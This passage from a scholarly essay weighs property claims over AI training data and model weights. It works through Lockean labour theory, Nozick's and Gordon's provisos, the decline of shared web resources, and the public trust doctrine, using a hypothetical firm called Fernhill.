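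Kandpal and Raffel chose these assumptions so that their estimates would be too low. The same method prices the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. Even so, the data would have cost more than the training for every model, generally between 10 and 1,000 times more, and about 300 times more for OpenAI's GPT-4. The training costs covered hardware and energy, plus salaries for a few of the models. Of the ten companies they compared, eight would have had to spend more than a tenth of their annual revenue on the data, and three of those eight more than all of it. They conclude that developers should compensate the writers, and suggest royalties because few firms could pay the whole sum in advance.

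If Fernhill's 50 million contributors wrote 10 trillion words, the method gives about $21 billion, which is roughly $430 per contributor and a little over two years of Fernhill's revenue. If cost determined shares, authors would receive between 91 and 99.9 per cent of the combined total at ratios of 10 to 1,000, close to the share Locke credited to labour.

But replacement cost measures effort, while Fernhill's revenue depends on how useful the model is. Someone can spend a day writing a page that does nothing to improve a model, and the Olmo team discarded most of what the crawlers had collected. Nobody needs to replace the pages, because they still exist. The same pages can train ten firms' models, and it is unclear whether each firm would owe $21 billion or a tenth of it. Many authors also got what they wanted from writing, whether that was a salary, advertising income or the pleasure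 of winning an argument. Kandpal and Raffel themselves describe a software engineer who earns a promotion thanks to a blog post and owes the blogger nothing.

Researchers measure a page's contribution to value by estimating how much less likely a model's answer would become if that page had been missing from the training data. An exact measurement requires training a new model for each page removed. Kandpal and Raffel report that many of the approximations are still impractical for large models, and that those that need little compute are probably too inaccurate for deciding who gets paid.

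Even a perfect measurement would leave the shares in dispute. Fernhill would have nothing to sell without the contributors' pages and no model without the engineers, so the contributors as a group and the engineers each seem responsible for all of the value. If a single contributor withdrew her pages, the model would answer nearly every question as before, so she seems responsible for almost nothing, although her share is $430 when measured by replacement cost. A contributor therefore does much better by bargaining in a group than alone.

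### Customers who shape their own AI

Customers can also make a labour claim. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, an essay on the website of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that people increasingly tailor AI tools to their values and goals, and that mixing their labour with a tool in this way makes the personalised version more like their own property. His main purpose is to protect users from the state. He thinks officials should need a stronger reason to restrict a tool the more closely it fits one person.

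Locke's premises support part of users' labour claims. A woman who spends a year writing instructions for her AI assistant and filing her notes with it has a good claim to the instructions and notes. These are usually stored in separate files, which the software sends to the model with her requests, while the weights stay the same for every customer. A right to take the files to a competitor would protect her work. Claiming the weights too would be like claiming the sea after pouring a can of tomato juice into it, as in Nozick's example.

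Frazier uses the argument against governments, but Locke's labourer gains a right against everyone, including Fernhill. A customer who owned her assistant could therefore object when Fernhill retired the model it ran on. And if a year spent tailoring an assistant can create a property right, so can the years that authors spent writing.

Frazier, however, wants copyright to give way to training. Locke held that a person may take only what he can use before it spoils, and Frazier suggests that this rule might apply to studios and other owners who hoard data, and perhaps to firms that control scarce computing power. The comparison with data is strained, because films don't rot and people are still watching them. The rule seems to fit better with weights that Fernhill has withdrawn from sale and left on a disk.

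### The public and the common stock

Nobody in particular created the English language or the general knowledge in Fernhill's data. The public's claim to them starts from premise 1, that the raw materials belong to everyone, but it runs into trouble at premise 4 because the public never did the work as a body, and many of the people who shaped the language are long dead. Locke also used common ownership to show that individuals may take what they need without asking. On his argument, as under negative community, the public's share in the water in a fountain gives it no share in the water someone draws into a pitcher. To own data collectively, the public would need another source of title, such as the state-run trusts that the legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes.

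The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave common ownership a larger role in a 2001 chapter. In Chatterjee's reconstruction of her argument, Locke allowed private ownership only because people could not otherwise use the earth (premise 2). That is true of an apple, which only one person can eat. But ideas and methods are nonrival, meaning that one person's use doesn't prevent another's, and people get more out of them by sharing. Shiffrin concludes that Locke's reason for private ownership doesn't apply to ideas, so they should stay common.

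Shiffrin's reasoning seems to cover weights as well, though not the chips that run them. Fernhill could argue instead that it needed exclusive rights as an incentive to build the model. *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property* (Hughes 1988) describes a reading of Locke that fits this argument, on which society grants property because people will not work without a reward. Even on that reading, Fernhill could claim only as much exclusivity as it needed as an incentive.

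Chatterjee thinks Shiffrin's argument defeats patents but not copyright. A patent stops even an inventor who arrives at the same device on his own, whereas copyright stops only copying. Others remain free to write a similar story independently, so the first author has taken nothing from the stock they draw on. Fernhill's control of its file resembles copyright in this respect, since a rival could train a similar model on the same public pages without owing Fernhill anything. The rival would still need money and chips, and the pages would have to be available.

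It is uncertain whether Locke meant his theory of property to cover books. Mossoff holds that Locke applied it to intellectual property. Law & Liberty's *As Newton Meets the A-Bomb, So Locke Meets Copyright* disputes a related claim, that he endorsed copyright as a property right in 1695. He certainly opposed the publishing monopoly of his day, which the Licensing Act of 1662 gave to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers. When Parliament was about to renew the Act in 1693, according to the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright, Locke urged his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, to think of book buyers as well as booksellers. He complained that the stationers' monopoly on ancient Latin authors harmed scholars, who had to pay high prices for poor editions. Chatterjee notes that in a memorandum the following year, Locke objected to exclusive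 rights in any book that had been in print for fifty years and did not mention his theory of property.

A fifty-year limit would make little difference to weights, because a model loses most of its commercial value within a few years. Locke's complaint about the stationers' monopoly on Latin authors applies more directly to training data. The stationers had not written the books they kept other printers from publishing, and a developer that bought sole access to an archive of old newspapers would likewise keep its rivals from using articles it had not written.

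## Locke's provisos and the choice of baseline

Authors and engineers may both have a labour claim, but Locke limited what people could acquire through labour. The best-known limit, or proviso, appears in the fifth step of his argument and requires a labourer to leave enough and as good for others. Applying it to Fernhill means comparing how well off people are now with how well off they would be in some other situation, called the baseline. People can agree about everything Fernhill has done and still disagree about which baseline to use.

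### Locke's three limits

Locke explained the first limit with the example of a river. A man who takes a long drink injures nobody, because everyone else still has a whole river of the same water. Locke thought land had been just as plentiful when the world had few people. He accepted that an English common was different, because what remained after an enclosure would not be as good for the other commoners as the whole had been.

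Locke also thought that a farmer who encloses land adds to what everybody has. By his estimate, ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, so a farmer who lives off ten in effect gives ninety to mankind. Fernhill can similarly argue that its model gives people more than the open web did, which is probably true for many people. But the farmer's ninety acres stay open to anyone, while Fernhill can raise the price of its model or withdraw it.

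The second limit forbids taking more than one can use before it spoils. Locke allowed a man with too many plums to trade them for nuts that keep for a year, or for gold, and to keep any amount of gold. Fernhill escapes the limit in the same way by selling access for money. But Locke also held that if a man let the crops on his land perish, the land counted as waste and somebody else could take it. Outsiders might claim a retired model on the same grounds. Computing time is more like the plums, because an unused hour on a chip can't be stored.

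The third limit, charity, comes from Locke's *First Treatise*. *The Charitable John Locke* (2009) notes that Locke's main chapter on property does not mention it. In the *First Treatise*, Locke gives a person who cannot otherwise survive a title to enough of someone else's plenty to keep him from "extream want". He adds that owning land or goods can never give anyone a just power over another person's life. Lamb and Thompson examine the passage closely in *The Meaning of Charity in Locke's Political Thought*.

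This is close to what Aquinas said about the hungry man, and several Locke scholars think it creates a real right. One of them, Jeremy Waldron, holds that neither the rich nor the government may resist poor people who seize the surplus. Lamb and Thompson are less sure, because in an essay of 1667 Locke called giving alms a duty yet found nothing wrong with a law against giving them to beggars. They conclude that he saw charity as a disposition more than an act. The limit covers few disputes about AI on either reading. It might cover the nurse with the poisoned patient, but not an illustrator whose income has fallen to $25,000, because she can still feed herself.

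### Nozick's weaker proviso

Nozick pointed out a logical problem with the first limit when a resource runs out. The last person to take some of it leaves nothing for the next person, so he breaks the rule. But then the taker before him also broke it, by leaving him nothing he could rightfully take, and so on back to the first taker. If nobody can meet the rule today, it seems that nobody has ever owned anything permanently.

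When one person takes something as property, others lose the chance to own it and may also lose the free use of it. Nozick thought only the loss of use should count, and only if it leaves them worse off. Under this weaker rule, nobody can complain of having missed the chance to own the leading AI model, but someone who can no longer freely use public pages may have a complaint.

Nozick also excluded harm from competition, so if a person turns unowned materials into something that another person already sells, the seller's lost income does not count. The illustrator's lost commissions would therefore not count, although courts do weigh lost sales when they apply fair use. But Nozick's exclusion assumes that the materials had no owner, and some of Fernhill's were the illustrator's own drawings. For those she has to rely on her labour claim.

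In Nozick's examples, the weaker proviso still forbids a person to take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. It also forbids an owner to charge what he likes if his hole becomes the only one because all the others dried up, even though that was not his fault. Nozick added that the case would be different if the hole had survived because of precautions the owner took. The proviso does allow a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals to refuse to sell it except on his own terms. Other people can get the same chemicals, so he has deprived them of nothing, and without him they would have had no drug.

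When Fernhill finished training its model, it was much like Nozick's researcher, since the pages were still online and anyone with enough money could have trained a rival. If websites then close to crawlers, Fernhill begins to look more like the owner of the water hole. Its stored copy of the old web is one of the few good sources left, and Fernhill is partly responsible for the scarcity if the sites closed because of what it and similar firms did with their pages. The comparison is imperfect, because Common Crawl's archives are still public and people don't need training data to survive. Nozick thought a free market would almost never violate his proviso, because he believed life without private property was so poor that only a catastrophe could push anyone below that level.

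Nozick suggested that a patent should expire at about the time when somebody else would have come up with the same invention, because patents also bind independent inventors. By that reasoning, if rivals would have matched Fernhill's model within eighteen months, an exclusive legal right to that kind of model should last no longer than eighteen months. It does not imply that Fernhill must publish the file, since secrecy, like copyright, blocks only copying.

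### Equal shares

Nozick admitted that he had not worked out where the baseline should be, and his critics on the left think he set it far too low. Cohen (1986) warned that combining self-ownership with unequal shares of natural resources readily leads to unlimited inequality. Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, follows Cohen in objecting that Nozick lets a "first grabber" take every opportunity for gain, provided that everyone else lives no worse than a hunter-gatherer. As a left-libertarian, Otsuka thinks people fully own themselves but have equal claims to the natural world. He would let someone take an unowned resource only if everyone else could still acquire an equally advantageous share, meaning one that would let them live equally well.

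Hillel Steiner, another left-libertarian, would let people take what they like as long as they pay every member of society an equal share of the market value of the rights they claim (Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*).

Otsuka wants people to have equal opportunities. If two people start with the same resources and one works while the other lies on a beach, he sees nothing unfair in the resulting difference in wealth. By this standard, a web company that ignored AI while everyone could crawl the web freely would have little to complain about. But the founders of a new start-up who were still at school then could fairly say they never had that chance.

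It is doubtful that these rules apply to data at all. Vallentyne and colleagues define natural resources as things that no human being has transformed, which excludes web pages and weights. Language is harder to classify because everybody alive inherited it, and Steiner has argued that the genetic information people are born with is a natural resource, so a resource need not be physical. But people made languages. Even if the patterns in language did count, Steiner's payment would depend on the rights Fernhill claims over them, and Fernhill would owe almost nothing because it doesn't stop anyone else from studying English. The rules apply much more directly to the land, minerals and energy that Fernhill's data centres use.

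Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003), a blog post on Otsuka's theory, raises the practical objection that someone who wants to take something needs to know far less under an absolute standard. Fernhill could find out whether a forum had closed, but it could hardly find out whether eight billion people had equal chances of a good life.

### Gordon on things people come to depend on

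Wendy Gordon, whose reading of "another's Pains" limits an author's complaint to injury, is also the main theorist of the proviso in intellectual property. *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (Gordon 1993) starts from the duty not to harm people. An author may object to copying because it can harm the author. But a right based on that duty cannot entitle the author to harm other people's use of the common stock, so the common stock takes priority when the two conflict. Lunney (2019), in *A Natural Right to Copy*, says that this inverted the natural-rights case for copyright by showing that such a right need not be very broad or perpetual.

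Gordon argues that exclusive rights in a new creation can harm people, though many economists had assumed otherwise. John Stuart Mill thought that people lose nothing when someone keeps them from a thing that would not otherwise have existed. In Gordon's counterexample, a chemist invents an enzyme made from common ingredients. It improves people's health, and the authorities add it to the drinking water. Some people then become unable to digest ordinary food without it. If the chemist now forbids everyone else to make it, those people will starve even if they have plenty of food. The common stock of food is as large as before, but it is no longer as good for them.

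Gordon's baseline is a world in which the creation never existed, and each person may use the creation as far as she needs to be no worse off than in that world. Suppose schools rebuild their teaching around Fernhill's model, and the forums where students used to find help close for lack of visitors. A student who then loses access to the model is worse off than if nobody had built it, even if every book is still in the library. By Gordon's reasoning, she may use the model enough to make up the difference, even if she is not destitute. Few people now depend on AI as heavily as Gordon's patients depend on the enzyme, so most could not yet make this argument.

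Gordon also described a remedy between exclusion and free use. If the inventor of the symphony had made every musician $100 richer, he could not forbid others to write symphonies, but he could charge them up to $100, since a composer who paid that much would be no worse off than before the invention. Suppose the start-up trains its own model on Fernhill's answers, a technique known as distillation, and earns $3 million more as a result. If the closing of the web had left it with no equally good source, Gordon's rule would let it go ahead and let Fernhill collect up to $3 million. She thought the scheme suited only commercial users and would be hard to run, because someone would have to decide how much of a firm's income came from the borrowed work.

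### Three people and three baselines

Otsuka's rule compares people with one another, but Locke's first limit and its descendants in Nozick and Gordon compare each person with herself in another situation. A taking passes if, for every person affected,

position after the taking − position at the baseline ≥ 0.

Three examples illustrate Fernhill's effects. An illustrator earned $40,000 a year before the model appeared and earns $25,000 now, because former clients generate their own pictures. Her own use of the model is worth $2,000 a year to her after she has paid for it, so her position is $27,000. A student gains $500 a year. A start-up that wants to train its own model would have to pay $50 million for data instead of $1 million, because websites have closed to crawlers and now sell licences. That price is realistic. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal in which OpenAI pays the publisher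 News Corp more than $250 million over five years, or at least $50 million a year.

In the first baseline, nobody built the model. In the second, Fernhill built it and published the weights. The illustrator would still have lost the same clients in the second baseline, because the clients could have used the published model. Suppose competition among the firms running it would have saved her and the student $200 a year each in fees, and the start-up could have built on the weights with only $10 million of extra data.

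In the third baseline, Fernhill needed a licence. Suppose that 20,000 illustrators bargained together and won $3,000 a year each, or $60 million in total. Fernhill could absorb this without raising its prices, since it is 0.6 per cent of revenue. The same rule would apply to the start-up, so it would pay $60 million for the pictures and $1 million for crawling.

| | Position now | Compared with no model | Compared with a shared model | Compared with a licensed model |
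|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | $27,000 a year | −$13,000 | −$200 | −$3,000 |
| Student | $500 a year better off than with no model | +$500 | −$200 | $0 |
| Start-up | $50 million for data | −$49 million | −$40 million | +$11 million |

Fernhill fails on all three baselines, but different people are worse off under each. Compared with no model, the illustrator and the start-up are worse off. If losses from competition do not count, as Nozick thought, the illustrator is $2,000 better off and only the start-up can complain. Compared with a shared model, all three lose, though the illustrator's loss is tiny because she would have lost the commissions to the model whoever held the file. Compared with a licensed model, only the illustrator is worse off. The start-up is better off than if every developer had needed permission from the start.

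The choice of baseline depends on which of Fernhill's acts people object to. Someone who objects to the copying should compare the present with a world where Fernhill did not copy, or copied with permission. Someone who objects to Fernhill keeping the weights private should compare the present with a world where Fernhill shared them.

Each comparison has a weakness. The licensed baseline assumes that the illustrator had a right to refuse, so it can't prove that she had one. The shared baseline assumes that somebody would have built the model and given it away. If Fernhill would have built nothing without the prospect of exclusive sales, the student has not lost $200, because there would have been no model to share. The Allen Institute's published models show that somebody could build and share a model, though perhaps a weaker one.

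The no-model baseline has a different problem. If Fernhill had never existed, another firm would probably have trained on the same pages, and the illustrator would have lost her clients anyway. If ten firms had trained on them, each could truthfully claim that it alone made no difference to her. The better comparison is with a world in which no firm trained on those pages. Nozick's theory allows for this, since he forbade owners to push people below the baseline, whether they acted together or alone.

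Defenders of Fernhill can also move the baseline further back, to a world without private property. The illustrator lives much better than a hunter-gatherer, so the test becomes very easy to pass. Nozick sometimes reasoned this way about the whole system of property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* calls this reasoning inappropriate for him, because his theory is for judging particular acts.

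### Setting gains against losses

Suppose a million students gain $500 each and 20,000 illustrators lose $13,000 each. The gains come to $500 million and the losses to $260 million, so people are $240 million better off in total. If the proviso applies to the total, Fernhill satisfies it.

Gordon rejects that reading. She argues that a market economy nearly always produces a net gain, so a proviso about totals would restrict almost nothing. Locke was concerned with what each person had inherited, and nothing in his argument lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. Nozick also judged the position of the people who lose, but he allowed the taker to compensate them. Fernhill could pay the 20,000 illustrators their $260 million with 2.6 per cent of its revenue. The students' gains show that compensation is affordable, but the illustrators are compensated only if some of the money reaches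 them.

Gains and losses can offset each other more easily when they fall on the same person, so the $2,000 that the illustrator gets from the model counts towards her position. Gordon accepts this for money, but she thinks hardly anything could make up for lost freedom of expression. If Fernhill's terms of service stopped a journalist from quoting the model's false answers to rebut them, a free subscription would not compensate her.

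### Does copying always leave "as good"?

Copying a page leaves the original in place, but people react to the copying, and the common stock can get worse in at least three ways. Site owners may shut out crawlers, contributors may stop writing, and people may fill the shared spaces with poor machine-written work.

The best-known evidence on closure comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group that audits training datasets. Its paper *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that feed widely used datasets. In a single year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5 per cent of all the text in one of those datasets, C4, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per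 cent of C4.

These figures support the start-up's complaint much more than the student's, because a page that bars crawlers usually stays open to human readers. The site owners were also exercising their rights. Even so, a firm that had crawled in 2022 kept its copies, while a firm that arrived in 2024 faced rules that its older rival had helped to provoke. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that public datasets such as Common Crawl still limit what sellers can charge, since buyers can always use those instead. The datasets limit prices less as they lose the newest and best-maintained pages.

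The clearest study of whether people write less concerns Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to those sites. The quality of posts, as other users rated them, did not change significantly, and experienced users cut back as much as beginners did. This suggests that the public lost more than easy or repeated questions, which would have mattered little.

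A programmer who gets a good answer from a model may be better off that day than if she had posted her question online. But the next programmer cannot find the answer by searching, and other AI developers cannot train on it, while Fernhill can train on it if it keeps its customers' conversations and its terms allow this.

The results for Wikipedia are mixed. *Exploring the impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found no fall in views, visitors, edits or editors across twelve language editions, although views and visitors grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared individual articles and found that views and edits fell more for new, popular articles whose content overlapped with what ChatGPT could write. Edition-wide totals could easily hide such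 an effect.

The third kind of damage reached arXiv, the main server for free scientific preprints, in October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the server's managers limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the cap a stopgap. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The totals include both good and bad papers, so they don't measure how far the stock has declined. But the cap is also a loss, because a careful scientist with three papers ready now has to hold one back.

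### Enclosure of the scientific commons

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) compares these changes to enclosure, in which English landowners turned common land into private property between roughly 1600 and 1800. Commoners had held rights to graze animals, gather firewood and grow food on land that formally belonged to a lord. Many lost those rights and went to work in factories. Williams, an astronomer, follows the historian E. P. Thompson in calling enclosure a robbery, but grants that the commoners had been desperately poor and that some communities agreed to it, hoping to benefit.

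Williams argues that scientists and scholars are modern commoners. They draw on a shared literature and add to it, mostly without direct payment from readers, and rely on peer reviewers and editors to keep out bad work. Nobody could enclose this commons before, because information is hard to contain and no company could absorb all of it. AI companies now can, by turning the value of the papers into a private product while leaving the papers themselves where they were. Williams writes that the companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while the people who built the commons have so far received low billions, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books.

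Williams's comparison also covers harm to the people who maintain the commons. Maintainers of open-source software are sorting through large amounts of machine-written code, and Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions written with language models. Researchers counted more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025. Williams fears that volunteers will become discouraged, and a commons that depends on their goodwill could then decline even though nobody has removed anything from it.

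The obvious reply is that models add knowledge as well as use it. Williams accepts that AI has produced an impressive range of mathematical results, and considers whether AI companies resemble fertiliser makers, who sell farmers something that makes the land more productive. He answers that scholars, like subsistence farmers, mostly don't work for profit, while the companies want to amass fortunes. This is a weak answer under the proviso, because a fertiliser maker's greed does not leave the farmer worse off, and Locke's farmer enclosed land for his own benefit while adding to everyone's supply of food.

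It matters more whether the new knowledge returns to the common stock. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Any mathematician can read and build on those results without access to the model, so by Locke's measure OpenAI gave something back. A model's answer to a paying customer adds nothing to the common stock unless the customer publishes it.

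Enclosure took away both the land and the commoners' say in how to run it. Williams cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that commons last when their users control who may take part and have ways of governing themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes a governed commons from open access, and contrasts two datasets. Volunteers record the speech in Common Voice and dedicate it to the public domain, whereas LAION-5B's makers collected images and captions from the web without asking the people who had posted them. Wikipedia's editors could ban machine-written articles because they already had a way of making rules. People who write ordinary web pages have no shared way to make rules, so each site owner can only decide whether to close her own pages, and every closure makes the web a little worse for later start-ups.

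## The public trust doctrine and whether it reaches data and models

Where a commons has no rule-making body of its own, a government may be able to protect it. Aquinas and Locke wrote about what an owner owes other people, while the public trust doctrine mainly limits the state, which holds resources for the public. Citizens can sometimes sue to enforce the doctrine.

### From Roman shores to New Jersey oysters

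The *Institutes*, a textbook of Roman law that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century, lists the air, running water, the sea and the seashore as common to everyone by nature. Anyone could go to the shore if they respected the houses, monuments and other buildings there. Blumm and Engel note in *Proprietary and Sovereign Public Trust Obligations* that private property therefore already existed beside the common shore.

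Historians disagree about how much of the modern doctrine is Roman. Frier (2019), in *The Roman Origins of the Public Trust Doctrine*, finds that Roman jurists first treated the shore as public property, on which private builders needed permission, and later reinforced this rule with the popular idea that the shore was common to all. He thinks the result was broadly similar to a modern public trust, although the Romans were not trying to protect the environment. McGinn and Ruhl (2020) trace the Roman rule back centuries before Justinian and conclude that the American doctrine owes more to it than recent critics acknowledge.

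In England, Magna Carta (1215) called for the removal of fish traps that blocked the Thames and other rivers. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale distinguished private title to the land under tidal water from the public's right to use the water. He wrote that a subject could hold the title but could not use it to harm the public right.

The public trust doctrine entered American law through *Arnold v. Mundy* (1821), a New Jersey dispute over oysters. Arnold had staked off part of the bed of the tidal Raritan River and planted oysters there. He also had a deed to the riverbed from New Jersey's proprietors, whose title went back to a grant by King Charles II. When Mundy took some of the oysters, Arnold sued him for trespass and lost. Chief Justice Kirkpatrick of the New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned that tidal waters and the land beneath them were common to all the people. The sovereign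 held them "for the use of the citizen", and since the Revolution the people of New Jersey had been the sovereign. Their legislature could build dams or let a private party improve an oyster bed and collect the profits, but it could not make an absolute grant that took away every citizen's common right.

Arnold also based his claim on having planted the oysters himself, which is close to a Lockean labour claim. Kirkpatrick compared him to a fisherman who demands the exclusive right to a stretch of water because he has fished there for years. On this view, working on a common resource does not entitle anyone to keep others out of it.

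### The Chicago lakebed

The leading American case began in 1869, when the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including all of Chicago's outer harbour. The bill originally granted the land to the city, but legislators changed the recipient before passing it. The railroad paid nothing in advance but owed the state a percentage of whatever it earned from the land. It could not sell the lakebed or obstruct the harbour, but it could delay building indefinitely or lease out wharves on its own terms. In 1873 the legislature repealed the grant, and the railroad argued that the Constitution forbade the state to break its contract.

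The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the state in 1892 by four votes to three, with two justices not taking part. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a state holds the land under navigable water in trust for the benefit of its people, so that they can sail, trade and fish there. This differs from how it holds land that it intends to sell. He wrote that the state could no more give up this trust than it could give up its power to keep the peace.

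Field allowed a legislature to give a private party some of the land if the transfer promoted the public's interest in the water, as when a company builds a wharf that ships need, or if it did not substantially impair the public's interest in the land and water that remained. A grant of almost the entire harbour met neither condition, so the legislature could revoke it. Field also argued that a harbour's needs change, and that one legislature must not give away its successors' discretion. He admitted that he could cite no earlier decision against such a grant, and explained that no great city's harbour had ever passed into a private company's control.

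Justice George Shiras, in dissent, did not see how a state's power to grant land could depend on the size of the parcel. He thought the public should wait until the railroad interfered with its rights. If Illinois regretted the bargain, it could condemn the land, which means taking it and paying for it. Field left the question of payment mostly open, saying only that there might be improvements for which the state "ought to pay".

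### How courts apply the trust

In *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law*, the law professor Joseph Sax (1970) revived the doctrine as a tool for environmental lawsuits. Citizens had begun to sue the agencies responsible for protecting the public, over matters such as offshore oil leases and the destruction of parkland. *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine of Illinois Central* (Smith, 2021) reviews the three restrictions Sax set out for a government that holds trust property. The government must use the property for a public purpose and keep it available to the general public. It may not sell the property, even for a fair price. It must also maintain the property for particular types of use.

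The California Supreme Court addressed the duty to maintain in *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), a case about Los Angeles diverting water that would otherwise have reached Mono Lake. The court held that the state must consider the trust whenever it allocates water, and must protect trust uses "whenever feasible". Those uses included the lake's scenery, clean air and nesting birds as well as boating and fishing. The ruling required the state's water board to examine closely how the diversions affected the lake, rather than simply cutting off the city's supply.

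How closely judges examine a transfer of trust property depends on the state and the property, according to Huq's *The Public Trust in Data* (2021). For land that was never under water, Illinois judges ask only whether the legislature authorised the change clearly enough. For submerged land, they ask whether the main purpose is to benefit a private interest. Judges in Hawaii, Idaho, North Dakota and California take a "close look" at an agency's decision and its reasons. Wisconsin judges weigh five factors, including how much control the public keeps and whether the change disappoints people who already use the resource.

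The right to sue also differs between state and federal courts. Illinois residents can sue in state court over a public park without showing any special injury. Federal courts require a personal stake, which is why an appeals court set aside a trial judge's public trust ruling on plans for the Obama presidential centre in Chicago.

The legal scholar Thomas Merrill objects that this kind of enforcement creates a democratic deficit, because judges can override elected legislators. Huq replies that a democracy does not need all its institutions to answer to voters. Few people think elected leaders should have unlimited power over the police or the running of elections, for example. Merrill's objection is strongest when judges extend the trust to a new resource on their own initiative. It fits *Illinois Central* less well, because the Court upheld the legislature's 1873 repeal of its 1869 grant,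 and so gave later voters a choice that the grant would have taken from them.

The trust can also apply to property that the state does not own. In *Lamprey v. Metcalf* (1893), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that recreation such as sailing, fishing and skating was enough to give the public rights in a lake, whoever owned its bed. Blumm and Engel call this the "sovereign" side of the doctrine, because the state's duty comes from governing rather than from ownership. In 1971, California's highest court barred a landowner from filling in tidelands on his own property.

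It is uncertain whether the doctrine binds the federal government. In 2012 the US Supreme Court remarked in *PPL Montana v. Montana* that the doctrine "remains a matter of state law". A federal judge in Washington, D.C. relied on that remark the same year to dismiss a suit by young people who wanted the government to cut carbon emissions. Four years later a judge in Oregon let a nearly identical suit, *Juliana v. United States*, go forward, but an appeals court stopped it in 2020, ruling that judges could not order the remedy the plaintiffs wanted. Smith argues that the remark in *PPL Montana* played no part in the decision and rested on a misreading of a 1926 case, *Appleby v. City of New York*.

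*Appleby* also shows that the trust does not defeat every private title. New York had sold lots under the Hudson River to private buyers. It later built piers beside Charles Appleby's two lots and dredged the lots for its own tenants' ships. His estate won in the Supreme Court, and his heirs eventually received about $3.1 million.

### Huq's trust for personal data

Huq proposes that cities and states adopt the public trust as a legal form for personal data, meaning information that singles out one person from others. His subject is the records that phones, apps, sensors and social networks collect, not generative AI, although he mentions training data for facial recognition.

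A city would create the trust by ordinance, so elected officials rather than judges would decide whether to have one. Huq would start with location data, such as the routes of hired cars and the readings of sensors in public places. The city could later add data from shopping sites, social networks and home devices such as Amazon's Alexa. The trust would cover data that residents produce within the city and perhaps data that visitors produce, since the two are hard to tell apart.

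Under the ordinance, the state or city would hold legal title to the data as trustee and would have to manage it for the benefit of the public, its beneficial owner. Companies would keep the files on their own servers, in the city or elsewhere, but would have to follow the city's rules. Huq prefers private custody because it would not give the police or other officials a new store of information to search.

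Companies could still use the data commercially if they accepted limits and paid a fee or a share of their profits, which the trust would spend to benefit residents. A firm whose street sensors record faces, for instance, might have to agree not to let anyone train facial recognition systems on the images. The city could also ask for something useful in return for access, such as location data that helps health officials find outbreaks.

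Huq proposes that a public official, such as an attorney general, serve as data trustee and enforce these terms. The trustee could demand an account of how a company uses the data, ask a judge to stop a forbidden use, recover data from a company that had misused it, and seek fines. In an extreme case, the trustee could ask a judge to dissolve the company. Private citizens could also sue, including against the city itself if it had sold or licensed data improperly.

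Some cities already do part of this. Since 2019 New York has required Uber and Lyft to report the time, place, route and fare of each trip, and it uses the reports to study traffic and enforce a minimum wage for drivers. New York does not claim title to the data. Huq thinks a public trust would add continuing supervision and make it harder for a later government to abandon the rules.

### Government records

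A public trust claim over AI is strongest where the state already owns the material. Suppose Illinois has 40 million pages of old court files on paper. A firm called Fernhill offers to pay the $4 million cost of scanning them, on condition that no other firm may ever train on the scans.

Under Field's conditions, the scanning resembles a wharf, since it makes the records easier for everyone to use. The permanent exclusive right looks more like the grant of the harbour. A judge might accept two years of exclusivity, particularly if the public could read and search the scans in the meantime. She could strike down the permanent right and leave Fernhill its copy. Illinois might then owe Fernhill for the scanning, as Field suggested for the railroad's improvements.

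Huq argues that the public trust can cover data even though data is nonrival, because courts have used the trust to stop exclusively private use from spoiling a resource, as well as to stop people from using it up. Nonrivalry does narrow the claim. Ships can crowd a harbour, but a data licence that lets other firms have the same files leaves the public with as much as before. Illinois could probably sell Fernhill a nonexclusive copy at any price, as long as everyone else could still get one.

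Judges would first have to accept that information can be trust property. Sandeen (2026), in *A Public Trust Theory of Government Information*, argues that they should, because information and knowledge are critical public goods. She writes that Justinian could not have considered them because he lived centuries before the printing press, and that as the doctrine developed, the nature of the good often mattered more than who owned it. State courts have already extended the doctrine from rivers to groundwater, dry beaches, wildlife and, in Pennsylvania, the air. These are all physical resources, though, so extending it to court files would be a larger step. A state legislature could remove the doubt by declaring the state's records trust property. A challenge to a federal agency's exclusive deal would also depend on whether the doctrine binds the federal government, which is disputed.

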